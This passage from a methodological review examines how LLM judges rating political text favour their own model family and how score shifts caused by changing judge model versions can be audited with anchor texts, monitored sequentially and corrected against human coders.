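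In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures preference for the family rather than for the exact model.

A judge can give its own model family more support than other families because that family's answers are stronger. Support here is the share of comparisons won, with a tie counting as half. The difference in support had a correlation of 0.95 with the general strength of each family's answers. Qwen looked strongly biased (+0.160) and had the strongest answers, while Yi looked unbiased (-0.004) and had the weakest.

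The researchers then compared how the four judges rated each family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained 7.6 percentage points from their own judge. Across all four families, the gain ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Adding blind human verdicts to the regression, for the 248 comparisons that had them, didn't reduce the gain.

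A judge's strictness can't distort this comparison, because every judge awards the same number of wins. It could distort an extremity study that uses pointwise scores, so the researcher would still need to account for the judge effect.

Ansari and colleagues found the effect in much newer models. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher in a list of eight than the other judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average for answers from the judge's own family was 1.27, but this includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show that the other model in the family benefited. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so a judge that ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did could be right in some cases.

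### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Ansari and colleagues found that hiding the writer's name, an obvious precaution as it is with party and national labels, didn't reduce self-preference. When the judges ranked the answers to 200 of the questions again with each model's name shown, their average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, changed only a document's filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing quality of four documents that Popov had written, on a scale from 0 to 10. Compared with the two rival names, the name of the judge's own family changed the average score by -0.04 for GPT, -0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. For Claude, the change ranged from -0.56 on one document to +0.75 on another, so the average over four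 documents predicts the effect on other documents poorly.

In a second experiment, the same three judges rated 90 texts written by models from the three families. With an uninformative filename, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than its general strictness and the other judges' scores predicted, and Gemini scored its own 0.55 points higher. Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower than predicted. The writing itself mattered more than the family name attached to it, since putting the right family's name on these texts instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for GPT and Claude and 0.16 for Gemini. Because self-preference can also be negative, a standard correction would not work for every judge.

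*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for such differences and excluded two judges that gave almost every set the same score, the average own-set effect was 0.003. The effect varied considerably between judges, so the near-zero average doesn't mean that each judge was neutral.

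The researchers then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The direction of the effect depends on what the judge is rating, so one can't infer from these results whether an "own" label would make a political text look milder.

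Labeling a text "your own" may affect a judge's rating where "from Claude" doesn't because a model has to know its own name to connect the second label to itself. Names also carry reputations. A prompt for rating extremity doesn't need such a label, but a pipeline in which a model drafts a text and then scores it in the same conversation accidentally shows the model that the text is its own.

### Four explanations

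The simplest explanation is that the judge recognises its own text and rewards it. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Chae and colleagues' own label experiment shows that information about authorship can change a score. But showing the names did not strengthen the effect in the medical study, as it should have if recognition caused most of it.

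A judge may favour text from its own family without recognising it, because the wording is easier for it to predict. Awuni and colleagues measured this for the first 400 characters of every answer. The judge assigned the typical token a probability of about 0.50 if the answer came from its own family and 0.25 if it came from another. Adding this likelihood to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, leaving a small family effect. This doesn't mean familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because a common factor could make an answer both easier to predict and more favourably rated.

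Chae and colleagues treat their blind result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, since each model's selections followed a recognisable pattern but earned no bonus. This evidence is weak because the models chose the sentences but did not write them, so familiar wording could still matter in ordinary text. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an outside model rewrite two models' answers in a uniform style. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the rate three other models gave those answers. After the rewriting, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version.

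Shared training data could produce both familiar wording and similar judgments. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations and found self-preference of 2.1 and 1.1 points, respectively. The developers' own chat versions, which had different training, showed 6.1 and 7.6 points. The result fits the explanation, but training on the same data also makes the two models' answers more alike, so a judge has fewer differences on which to base a preference.

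Finally, a model may write to the same standards it uses to judge. If its training rewarded cautious answers with many qualifications, it will tend to produce them and rate them highly. Removing the rubric in the medical study left the effect almost unchanged, at 1.26 places, although a rubric might be expected to replace the model's own standards.

Standards that all model families share are harder to detect. In the notes to its published code for measuring political even-handedness, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar comparison agreed on 85%. If every judge favours the style of chatbots over that of people, neither comparing judges nor the same-family term will reveal it. Detecting it requires a sample that includes human-written texts scored by human coders.

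### From quality to political extremity

None of the experiments above measured extremity. Favouring a text on a quality scale means rating it higher, but on a left-right scale it could mean rating it closer to the centre, or closer to the side the judge leans towards, or it could mean nothing.

One hypothesis is that a judge scores its own family's politics as milder because they match what it treats as neutral. Suppose a family's chatbots usually support moderate rent control. A judge from that family might treat this position as the default and give it a 0 where coders give it a -2. The judge would also give a 0 to a human politician who made the same proposal, so the bias would be a misplaced centre rather than a preference for the family's texts. The three judges in *PoliticsBench* were chosen for their different leans but scored the balanced answer almost identically, which is some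 reason to doubt the hypothesis.

The closest evidence on political text measures even-handedness or bias, not extremity. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic's automated method rated two Claude models 95% even-handed, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The graders were Claude models, and these figures don't include scores from another family's judge. Without that comparison, neither Claude's lead over GPT-5 nor its place behind Gemini shows whether the graders favored their own family.

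Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade answers to 250 of the prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4, which belongs to neither family. GPT-5 had sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. This is a disagreement about the rubric, but a researcher who looked only at the scores could easily have mistaken it for family bias.

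*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* comes closest to testing the hypothesis, because it includes folded ratings of political bias and Grok judged its own family's encyclopedia. The gap between the two encyclopedias was 0.20 points smaller in Grok's ratings than in Claude's. Neither encyclopedia is Claude's work, so if the two judges were equally strict, this interaction of -0.20 would reflect only Grok's own-family effect. But they may not have been equally strict, and a judge that rates most articles as neutral will show small gaps between any two sources.

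Other researchers avoid the problem instead of measuring it. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge and tested no Anthropic models. GLM-4.7, from a different family, rescored all the answers, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Both judges' scores supported the same main conclusions. This design is sensible for an extremity study too, but it is difficult to use when the study must cover every major family.

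### An experiment on political text

To test the hypothesis, one model from each of three families could write texts on 20 policy issues at five assigned positions, from far left to far right. People would write a matching set, for a total of 400 texts. Trained coders from both sides of politics would score the texts without knowing the source. One judge from each family would then score every text on a signed scale, using a separate prompt for each. The judges should be different models from the writers, because otherwise a judge's preference for its own writing would look like a preference for its family's.

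Assigning the positions holds the politics fixed, so this part tests only the effect of the writing. A second part would test the effect of the politics. Each family would answer the 20 questions freely, and people would rewrite those answers in their own words without changing the position. In a third part, the judges would score some of the texts again with a note that the text is their own or another model's.

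The explanations predict different results. "Milder" here means closer to the centre than the coders' scores and the other judges' scores would predict.

| Explanation | Own family's texts at assigned positions | Human rewrites of the family's free answers | Any text with an "own" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | milder | not milder | no change |
| The judge's sense of normal | no milder than human texts at the same position | milder | no change |
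| Reaction to stated authorship | not milder | not milder | milder |

More than one of these explanations could be true. If the judges are open-weight models, the researcher can also record the probability each judge assigns to each text and check whether the most probable texts get the mildest scores.

The own-family effect can be estimated by comparing a judge's scores with those of the other two judges, both on its own family's texts and on the human ones. With 100 texts per source and independent errors of 1 point in single scores, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.17 points, so a half-point effect would be easy to detect. But left-wing and right-wing texts need separate estimates, and with 40 texts on each side the standard error rises to about 0.27. Detecting a half-point effect on only one side would therefore take at least twice as many issues.

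## Keeping scores comparable when the judge model changes

Suppose a researcher has scored a parliament's speeches every month since 2024 with the same rubric and judge model. The provider then retires the model, the researcher switches to its successor, and average extremity rises from 2.1 to 2.6 within a month. The researcher can't tell from the trend line alone whether the speeches became more extreme or the new judge just gives higher scores.

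Researchers face this choice often. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, counted four new versions of ChatGPT between July 2024 and March 2025. The jumps can also be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 judges mark 2,377 essays and measured the effect of five replacements on the 977 Portuguese ones, which are scored from 0 to 1,000:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
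| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | -19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | -71 |

All five changes were larger than chance could explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. The Sonnet models became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would have concluded that the second group's writing was 133 points worse.

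Correlation doesn't measure this kind of shift. Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated with the human marks at 0.51 and Sonnet 4.6's at 0.53, so by that statistic the update looked like a slight improvement. Benoit and colleagues found a correlation above 0.95 when they rescored manifestos after three months, but that doesn't rule out a shift either.

### What pinning a version fixes

The first precaution is to pin the judge by requesting one dated version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, warn that OpenAI silently updates the models behind names containing "latest". A researcher who uses one of these names may not know that the judge has changed.

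A pinned model can still become unavailable. During the essay study, the provider closed Claude Sonnet 4 to accounts like the researcher's after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that recording the version and the prompt helps, but older models can be hard to recover.

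A fixed model version's behaviour can still change, because the provider also controls the hardware and software that run it. In *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, researchers gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question every three hours for about three months. Its average performance rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variance. This physics result doesn't show how much political scores would vary, but it is a reason to spread a large scoring job over different hours and days.

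Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model's weights, so they can still use the model after it is retired. But many people run these models through a hosting company, and the weights are then only part of what they are using. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a hosted open-weight model as a service that differs between providers and changes over time.

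Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open-weight models classify sentences from British manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, through a service that passes each request to one of many hosts. The temperature was zero, so the answers should have been nearly identical, but only 26% to 92% of the sentences, depending on the model, got the same label every time. Choosing one host wouldn't have eliminated the variation, because for five of the eight models most of it arose within single hosts. When the researchers ran the task on their own hardware, the results were perfectly reproducible.

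For a long series of scores, the safest judge is an open-weight model on hardware the researcher controls, and the researcher should save the software version along with the weights. If that is impractical, the researcher should at least store every raw response with its date, host and settings.

### Three kinds of damage

Even a well-kept judge eventually becomes worth replacing. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what can go wrong when that happens. They took three pairs of neighbouring open-weight versions and had both members of each pair score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score for a text x as

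score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of the text on several criteria, w for the weight of each criterion, b for a constant, and g for the step that turns the total into a number on the scale. A new version of the judge can change w, b or g, and each change needs a different correction.

| What changes | What happens to the scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The constant b | The zero point moves, but the order of the texts stays the same | Recalibrate |
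| The weights w | Some texts trade places | Rescore the old texts, or keep the old judge |
| The step g | Different texts get the same score | Withdraw the new judge |

Recalibration can't correct for a change in how much weight a judge gives to different features of a text. Suppose a judge's extremity score is a text's policy extremity plus its hostility multiplied by a weight. A polite text has a policy extremity of 4 and a hostility of 0, and a rude one has 2 and 3. If the old judge gives hostility a weight of 0.2, the texts score 4.0 and 2.6. If the new judge gives it a weight of 0.8, they score 4.0 and 4.4, and the rude text becomes the more extreme one. A third text with a policy extremity of 2.6 and no hostility scores 2.6 with both judges. The rude text and the third text have the same old score but different new scores, so no formula that uses only the old score can convert both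 correctly.

Zhang and Yang found all three kinds of damage. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly moved the zero point. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations (SD) more lenient, both on the 48 anchors (a fixed set of proposals chosen for testing) and on 220 other proposals.

When the judge changed from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the average score on the 220 proposals fell by only 0.11 SD, which could be chance. But Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 SD lower than Gemma 3 did and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher, and these shifts largely cancelled out in the average. Changing an extremity judge could likewise shift the scores of left-wing and right-wing texts in opposite directions while barely changing the average.

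After the update to Mistral-Small 3.2, the judge no longer distinguished between most proposals and gave 93% of them the same score. A pipeline that selected the highest-scoring 30% would have replaced 59% of its selection, little better than the roughly 70% that random selection would replace.

Some of that turnover was noise, since running the old Mistral version twice changed 38% of its selection. After accounting for such noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 14 percentage points of turnover to the new version for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. By this measure, the switch to Gemma 4 reordered the proposals the most, even though its average had barely moved.

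Reading Mistral's explanations wouldn't have revealed the failure, because they were specific to each proposal and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones. Only the final scores had mostly stopped varying. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised their standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old model version's 0.94. The new version gave usable scores on a set of code reviews. A model's reputation, or its success with another rubric, is therefore weak evidence that it will work with this one.

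Zhang and Yang tested whether a new version scores differently because it knows more by adding the same neutral facts about each proposal to both versions' prompts. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 SD, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much. The facts covered few of the proposals' real weaknesses, so expert background notes might do better, but adding a paragraph of context to the prompt is unlikely to make two judges interchangeable.

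### Testing the new judge before using it

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on the 48 anchors. Twelve of these were known to be sound, twelve were known to be flawed, and 24 were ordinary proposals. The researcher asks three questions in order:

1. Does one score account for more than half of the new judge's answers, or are the sound and flawed anchors less than 0.30 SD apart? If so, don't use the judge.
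2. Do the old and new judges agree on the ranking less than each agrees with itself when repeated? If so, rescore the old texts or keep the old judge.
3. Do the two judges disagree about which side of the acceptance threshold more than 10% of the anchors fall on? If so, recalibrate.

The thresholds are conventions that the researchers formalized after seeing some of the data, then applied unchanged to two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, while DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its smaller one. Both new judges still separated sound from flawed proposals, and the audit's recommendation was to recalibrate.

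The second question is a stricter test than Zhang and Yang's conclusions suggest. Taken literally, all three open-weight pairs fail it, including Qwen, whose change they treat mainly as a shift in the zero point. Fitting a conversion on 40 anchors reduced the typical difference between Qwen's converted old scores and its new scores only from 0.83 to 0.81 points. Even a straight-line conversion fitted on all 220 proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. Recalibration can therefore keep monthly averages comparable, but a researcher who wants to name the ten most extreme speeches of the decade should score every speech with the same judge.

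A shift measured on anchors can also be too large or too small. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter on the anchors but 0.73 SD stricter on the larger set, whereas the Gemma shift was smaller on that set than on the anchors. Gemma 3 had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8. Zhang and Yang fitted a line through that narrow range and extended it to other proposals, which increased the average gap on those proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. Anchors should cover the whole scale, and both judges should also score a random sample of the texts under study.

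### How many anchors it takes

Two judges can be compared on fairly few texts if both score the same ones, because differences between the texts cancel out. In the essay study, a monitor that rescored 20 essays detected four of the five version changes with a probability of at least 86%. The fifth, from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, was a shift of only 19 points and took about 100 essays to detect. Changes on individual essays had an SD of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions, so the average over 20 essays had a standard error of 11 to 23 points, which makes a 19-point shift hard to detect.

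Monitoring agreement with the human marks is less efficient. *LLM Judges as Raters* had predicted that updates would change strictness but not weighted kappa, yet kappa also changed in four of the five cases. With 20 essays, however, monitoring agreement revealed the 133-point drop only 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the new judge was stricter or more lenient.

Adjusting each version's scores to the human marks on 100 anchor essays reduced the false 133-point decline to 0.1 points on average. Any single set of 100 essays left an error of up to about 13 points in either direction, so small differences between scores from before and after the model change should still be treated as uncertain.

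### A changed judge or changed texts

If the judge scoring the parliamentary series changes without notice, a researcher who sees extremity rise also has to work out whether the speeches or the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) solves this problem for companies that use a judge to monitor their chatbots. The current judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled anchors. New chatbot answers can't affect the anchors, so if the anchor scores change, the judge must have changed.

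It is difficult to decide when the scores have shifted. If an ordinary significance test is run after every new score, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, testing this way raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

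1 + λ(g - q)

where g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, q is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the score is known. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, and the stake doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. For a 10% risk of a false alarm, the researcher waits until the stake reaches 10. A second bet with the sign reversed looks for falling scores, and several bets at once need a higher threshold. An extremity study with four groups of anchors and two directions would need eight bets and a threshold of 80.

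A similar alarm monitors the incoming texts. If it goes off alone, the texts have probably changed. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the text alarm, the rule attributes the change to the judge. This holds even if the texts have changed too, because a changed judge doesn't provide reliable evidence about them.

Li tested this on chatbot answers with a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. In a second test, a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores, which looked like a decline in the chatbot. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly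 attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. On summaries of online posts, it did so in all 120 runs.

A researcher can detect a change without the human labels, because they stay the same and cancel when comparing two averages over the same anchors. But the researcher needs the labels to tell whether the new judge is closer to trained coders than the old one.

### What is known about political text

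The most detailed studies of changes in judge model version scored research proposals, school essays, chatbot answers and summaries. Their methods also apply to rating political extremity, but the size and direction of the score shifts they found do not.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss a 2024 political science paper by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who reran the same labelling tasks over several months. The language models' results varied more from one round to the next than those of crowd workers, except for a Llama model run on the researchers' own computers. The variation was large enough to affect estimates based on the labels and their statistical significance. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of crowd workers, and that several pools, or a new team of research assistants every month, might have varied just as much. The objection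 is fair, but even if human coders vary as much, variation in a model's labels can still make a researcher's trend line jump.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also propose a more realistic standard for replication than identical labels. They would run the judge several times, report the average and the spread, and accept a replication that falls within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations. This handles random variation in one model, but it won't catch a steady shift unless the margins also apply to the average score of each party or group.

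Tests on politicians' tweets show how replacing the judge model could create a false trend. GPT-5.5-mini missed 47% of the uncivil tweets and mislabelled 16% of the civil ones as uncivil. Gemma 4 missed fewer uncivil tweets but mislabelled more civil ones. A researcher who switched from GPT-5.5-mini to Gemma 4 would therefore find more incivility in the same tweets. Across three datasets, the choice of model could also reverse the sign of a regression result.

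Changing the judge model has also changed scores outside political text. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models rate how exposed jobs are to AI, using the same rubric and work tasks. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. An effect estimated for US counties was significantly negative with one model's scores and slightly positive with another's.

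No published study seems to have scored the same political texts with successive versions of a judge model and reported results for the left and the right separately, a comparison that is needed for tracking extremity over time.

### Anchors on both sides

An anchor set for the nine-point housing rubric could have ten texts at each point, as scored by trained coders. That makes 40 texts on the left, 40 on the right and ten at the midpoint. If the score change from the old judge to the new one has an SD of 0.8 points across texts, the average change has a standard error of 0.13 points for each side and 0.25 points for each level. The set can therefore detect a half-point shift on one side, but only larger shifts at a single level.

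Most anchors should be ordinary texts from the corpus, with party names handled as in the main study. Famous speeches make poor anchors because a newer model may recognise them. In Zhang and Yang's test, Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 only 12%, and the gap between the versions was somewhat larger for the recognised ones. Similarly, if a model recognises a politician's early speech, information about their later career might affect its rating. The anchors should also stay unpublished and out of the prompt's examples.

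The old judge should score the anchor texts before a replacement is under consideration, since it may become unavailable without much notice. Scoring each anchor three times also shows how much the old judge's scores vary on the same text. A candidate successor then scores the same anchors with the same rubric and settings, and both judges score several months of new texts.

Suppose the average signed scores come out like this:

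| Anchors | Old judge | New judge | Change in extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | -3.0 | -2.4 | -0.6 |
| Moderate left | -1.5 | -1.2 | -0.3 |
| Centre | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Moderate right | +1.5 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Far right | +3.0 | +3.6 | +0.6 |

The new judge shrinks scores on the left (negative) side to 0.8 times their old size and stretches those on the right (positive) side to 1.2 times, so the correct conversion divides negative scores by 0.8 and positive ones by 1.2. Mean extremity is 1.8 with both judges, so checking only that figure would miss the change. The mean signed score rises by 0.36, which could be mistaken for a shifted centre. Subtracting 0.36 from every new score would move centrist texts to the left and still leave the far right looking more extreme than the far left.

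Now take two parties whose speeches all fall on their own side of zero:

| | Extremity in 2025, old judge | Extremity in 2026, new judge | 2026 on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.25 |
| Right-wing party | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Without the conversion, the left-wing party seems to have become more moderate and the right-wing party more extreme. With it, the left-wing party has become more extreme and the right-wing party hasn't changed.

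The conversion fails near the right-hand end. An old score of +4 would have to become +4.8, but the scale stops at +4, so the new judge gives +4 to every text that the old judge put above about +3.3. Converting back can't recover the differences between those texts. Resolution is lost only at this end, and comparing left-wing with right-wing anchors would miss the loss. An audit of extremity scores therefore has to compare moderate with far anchors on each side for its first question, and check the ranking within each side for its second.

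If the order of the texts has changed, or one end of the scale has collapsed, the researcher has to keep the old judge or find another successor. If the new judge's ordering matches the coders' better than the old judge's did, the new judge can rescore the whole archive. Rescoring is the cleanest solution if the budget allows, because there is then no need to link scores from two judges. It changes figures that the researcher may already have published, so both versions should stay available.

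When a researcher has to join the old and new judges' scores into one series, the months that both judges scored provide the final test. The researcher fits the conversion on the anchors and applies it to the new judge's scores for those months. If the converted averages match the old judge's averages for each party, the scores can be joined. A graph should still show both judges' lines for the shared months and mark the date of the switch.

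### When politics itself moves

A judge model that never changes can still become a poor measure of extremity, because what counts as extreme can change. Leaving the European Union was a fringe demand in British politics in the 1990s but became government policy after the 2016 referendum. A researcher can reasonably score a speech calling for it against the politics of either the year it was given or one fixed year.

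Pinning the model doesn't determine which of these two measures a study uses. If the rubric says only "far right", a pinned judge applies whatever standard it learned from its training data, and its replacement may apply a more recent one. The anchor scores would then show that the zero point had moved. Recalibrating would restore the old standard, which suits a series with a fixed reference year but not one meant to follow current politics.

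To separate the two, the rubric has to fix the reference year, as the housing rubric does. Every few years, trained coders can rescore some of the anchors twice, once by the original year's standard and once by the current one. If their scores match the original scores under the original standard but not under the current one, politics has moved. Li also notes that anchors need refreshing when the human standard drifts.

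A pinned judge may score a radical demand as harmless, or return "NA", if the demand uses a slogan or coded phrase that appeared after the judge's training. The original anchors can't reveal this problem because they don't contain the new phrase. Researchers should therefore keep the original anchors and add some recent texts each year, scored by coders who follow current politics.

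## Correcting the scores and reporting a finding

Suppose a judge has scored 5,000 speeches from before an election and 5,000 from after it, and mean extremity has risen by 0.4 points. Some of that rise may be error. A researcher can add more judges in the hope that their errors cancel, or have coders score a sample of the speeches, measure the error and subtract it. Adding judges is cheaper, but it doesn't remove any error that the judges share.

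### What a panel averages away

Suppose k judges score the same texts. Each judge's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error in the judges' average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (k - 1)ρ) / k

If the judges' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and averaging nine judges cuts the typical error to a third of a single judge's. If ρ is 0.4, averaging nine judges cuts it only to 68%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 63%.

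The same formula shows how many independent judges would be as precise as the panel:

k / (1 + (k - 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones when they picked the better of two chatbot answers, so even a unanimous vote by all ten counts as only that many independent votes. A significance test that treats all ten votes as separate observations therefore understates the standard error, which should be about 1.7 times as large.

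Neither panel judged political text, so the exact numbers don't carry over. They may also be too optimistic for an extremity study, because a correlation only captures errors that vary from text to text. If all nine judges place every text one point too far to the right, their average is also one point too far to the right, but the correlation doesn't change.

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, treats language models like the experts in a political science survey, as fallible raters whose answers need pooling. Nine models from eight laboratories placed 80 parties from the Middle East and North Africa on up to 16 scales, each running from -10 to +10. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.86 and stayed there as the panel grew from five models to nine. Gara presents this only as evidence of reliability. The models learned from overlapping data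 and may share a view of the region that comes from English-language media. No statistic calculated from the models' scores alone could detect this. Independent human coders have not yet scored the parties.

A small pilot gives some support to that warning. The nine models had scored the parties from what they had learned in training. When one model instead scored 117 of the placements from cited documents, its scores moved by an average of 3.7 points. The typical gap between one model and the rest of the panel was only 1.9 to 2.3 points, so using the documents changed the scores more than switching models did. The pilot covered only one model and an early sample, but it suggests that judges may agree about a well-known party because they learned the same things about it in training, regardless of what the text they are given proposes.

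Sometimes the judges disagree because they interpret the question differently. One of Gara's scales runs from opposing a country's regime to supporting it. For Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew the Syrian government and now governs the country, five models gave scores of -9 or -10 and four gave scores between +7 and +8. Their explanations cited the same facts but used "the regime" to mean either the old government or the new one.

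The mean of those nine scores is about -2 and the median is -9. If one of the five had read the question the other way, the median would have been about +7. Averaging before folding, which is the right order for random noise, would give this group an extremity of about 2, although every score was at least 7 points from zero. Gara marks such a placement as contested and publishes a range. It also argues that no sharper definition can settle the placement, because choosing the regime is itself a political judgment. That seems right for a general database, but a researcher with a specific question can choose the regime in the rubric and report that choice.

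### Stable averages and unstable counts

Judges can disagree about many individual texts while their average scores still support the same finding. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's political answers change with the wording of the question, such as when it says "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". Ten models wrote answers about contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. Three judges (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) then scored each answer's stance on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the median score.

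Two judges put an answer in the same category (against, neutral or for) 61% to 72% of the time, depending on the pair. They agreed on 70% to 78% of answers from open-weight models but 40% to 58% of answers from closed-source ones.

The average effect of the wording hardly depended on the judge. All ten models shifted towards the side that the wording suggested, whichever of the three judges was used. Across this experiment and a second one with slanted premises, a single judge's estimate of the shift differed from the panel's by an average of 0.09 points.

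Counts were much less stable. The researchers also reported how often a change of wording moved a model's answer from one side of the issue to the other. For the open-weight models, this happened in 7.8% of question pairs when Command A rated the answers and in 20.5% when Llama 4 Scout did. Both rated the same answers, so the whole difference came from the judges.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two judges score the answers to two pairs of questions, with 3 as the neutral point:

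| | First pair | Second pair | Average difference | Pairs that change sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Judge B | 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

A count of "extreme" texts has the same weakness, because it depends on which side of a cut-off each text's score falls on. A study that reports such a count should give it separately for each judge.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also had three team members rate 200 answers. The median of their ratings correlated at 0.85 with the median of the judges' scores, and the two medians fell on the same side for 80.5% of answers. However, all 200 answers came from open-weight models, so this check did not cover the closed-source models, on which the judges agreed least.

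### Subtracting the judge's error

Coders can reveal the error that a panel keeps. They score a random sample of the texts, and the researcher calculates the judge's error on each one as the judge's score minus the coders' score. Then

corrected mean = judge's mean on all texts - judge's mean error on the coded sample

If the judge's mean is 2.1 and its scores on the coded texts are 0.9 points too low on average, the error is -0.9 and the corrected mean is 3.0. This works even if the judge is inaccurate. Because the coded texts are a random sample, the judge's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error over the whole collection.

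*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a general method for means, quantiles and regression coefficients. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the model that made the predictions, and the intervals get narrower as the predictions improve. But the coded texts must be a random draw from the texts that the finding is about, so the researcher can't drop the ones on which coders disagreed. The coders' scores must also measure what the researcher wants to measure.

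A simple random sample will contain few extreme texts. Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, allows the researcher to code some kinds of text more often than others. The researcher has to know every text's probability of selection, and none may be zero. Each coded text then gets the score

judge's score + (coders' score - judge's score) / probability of selection

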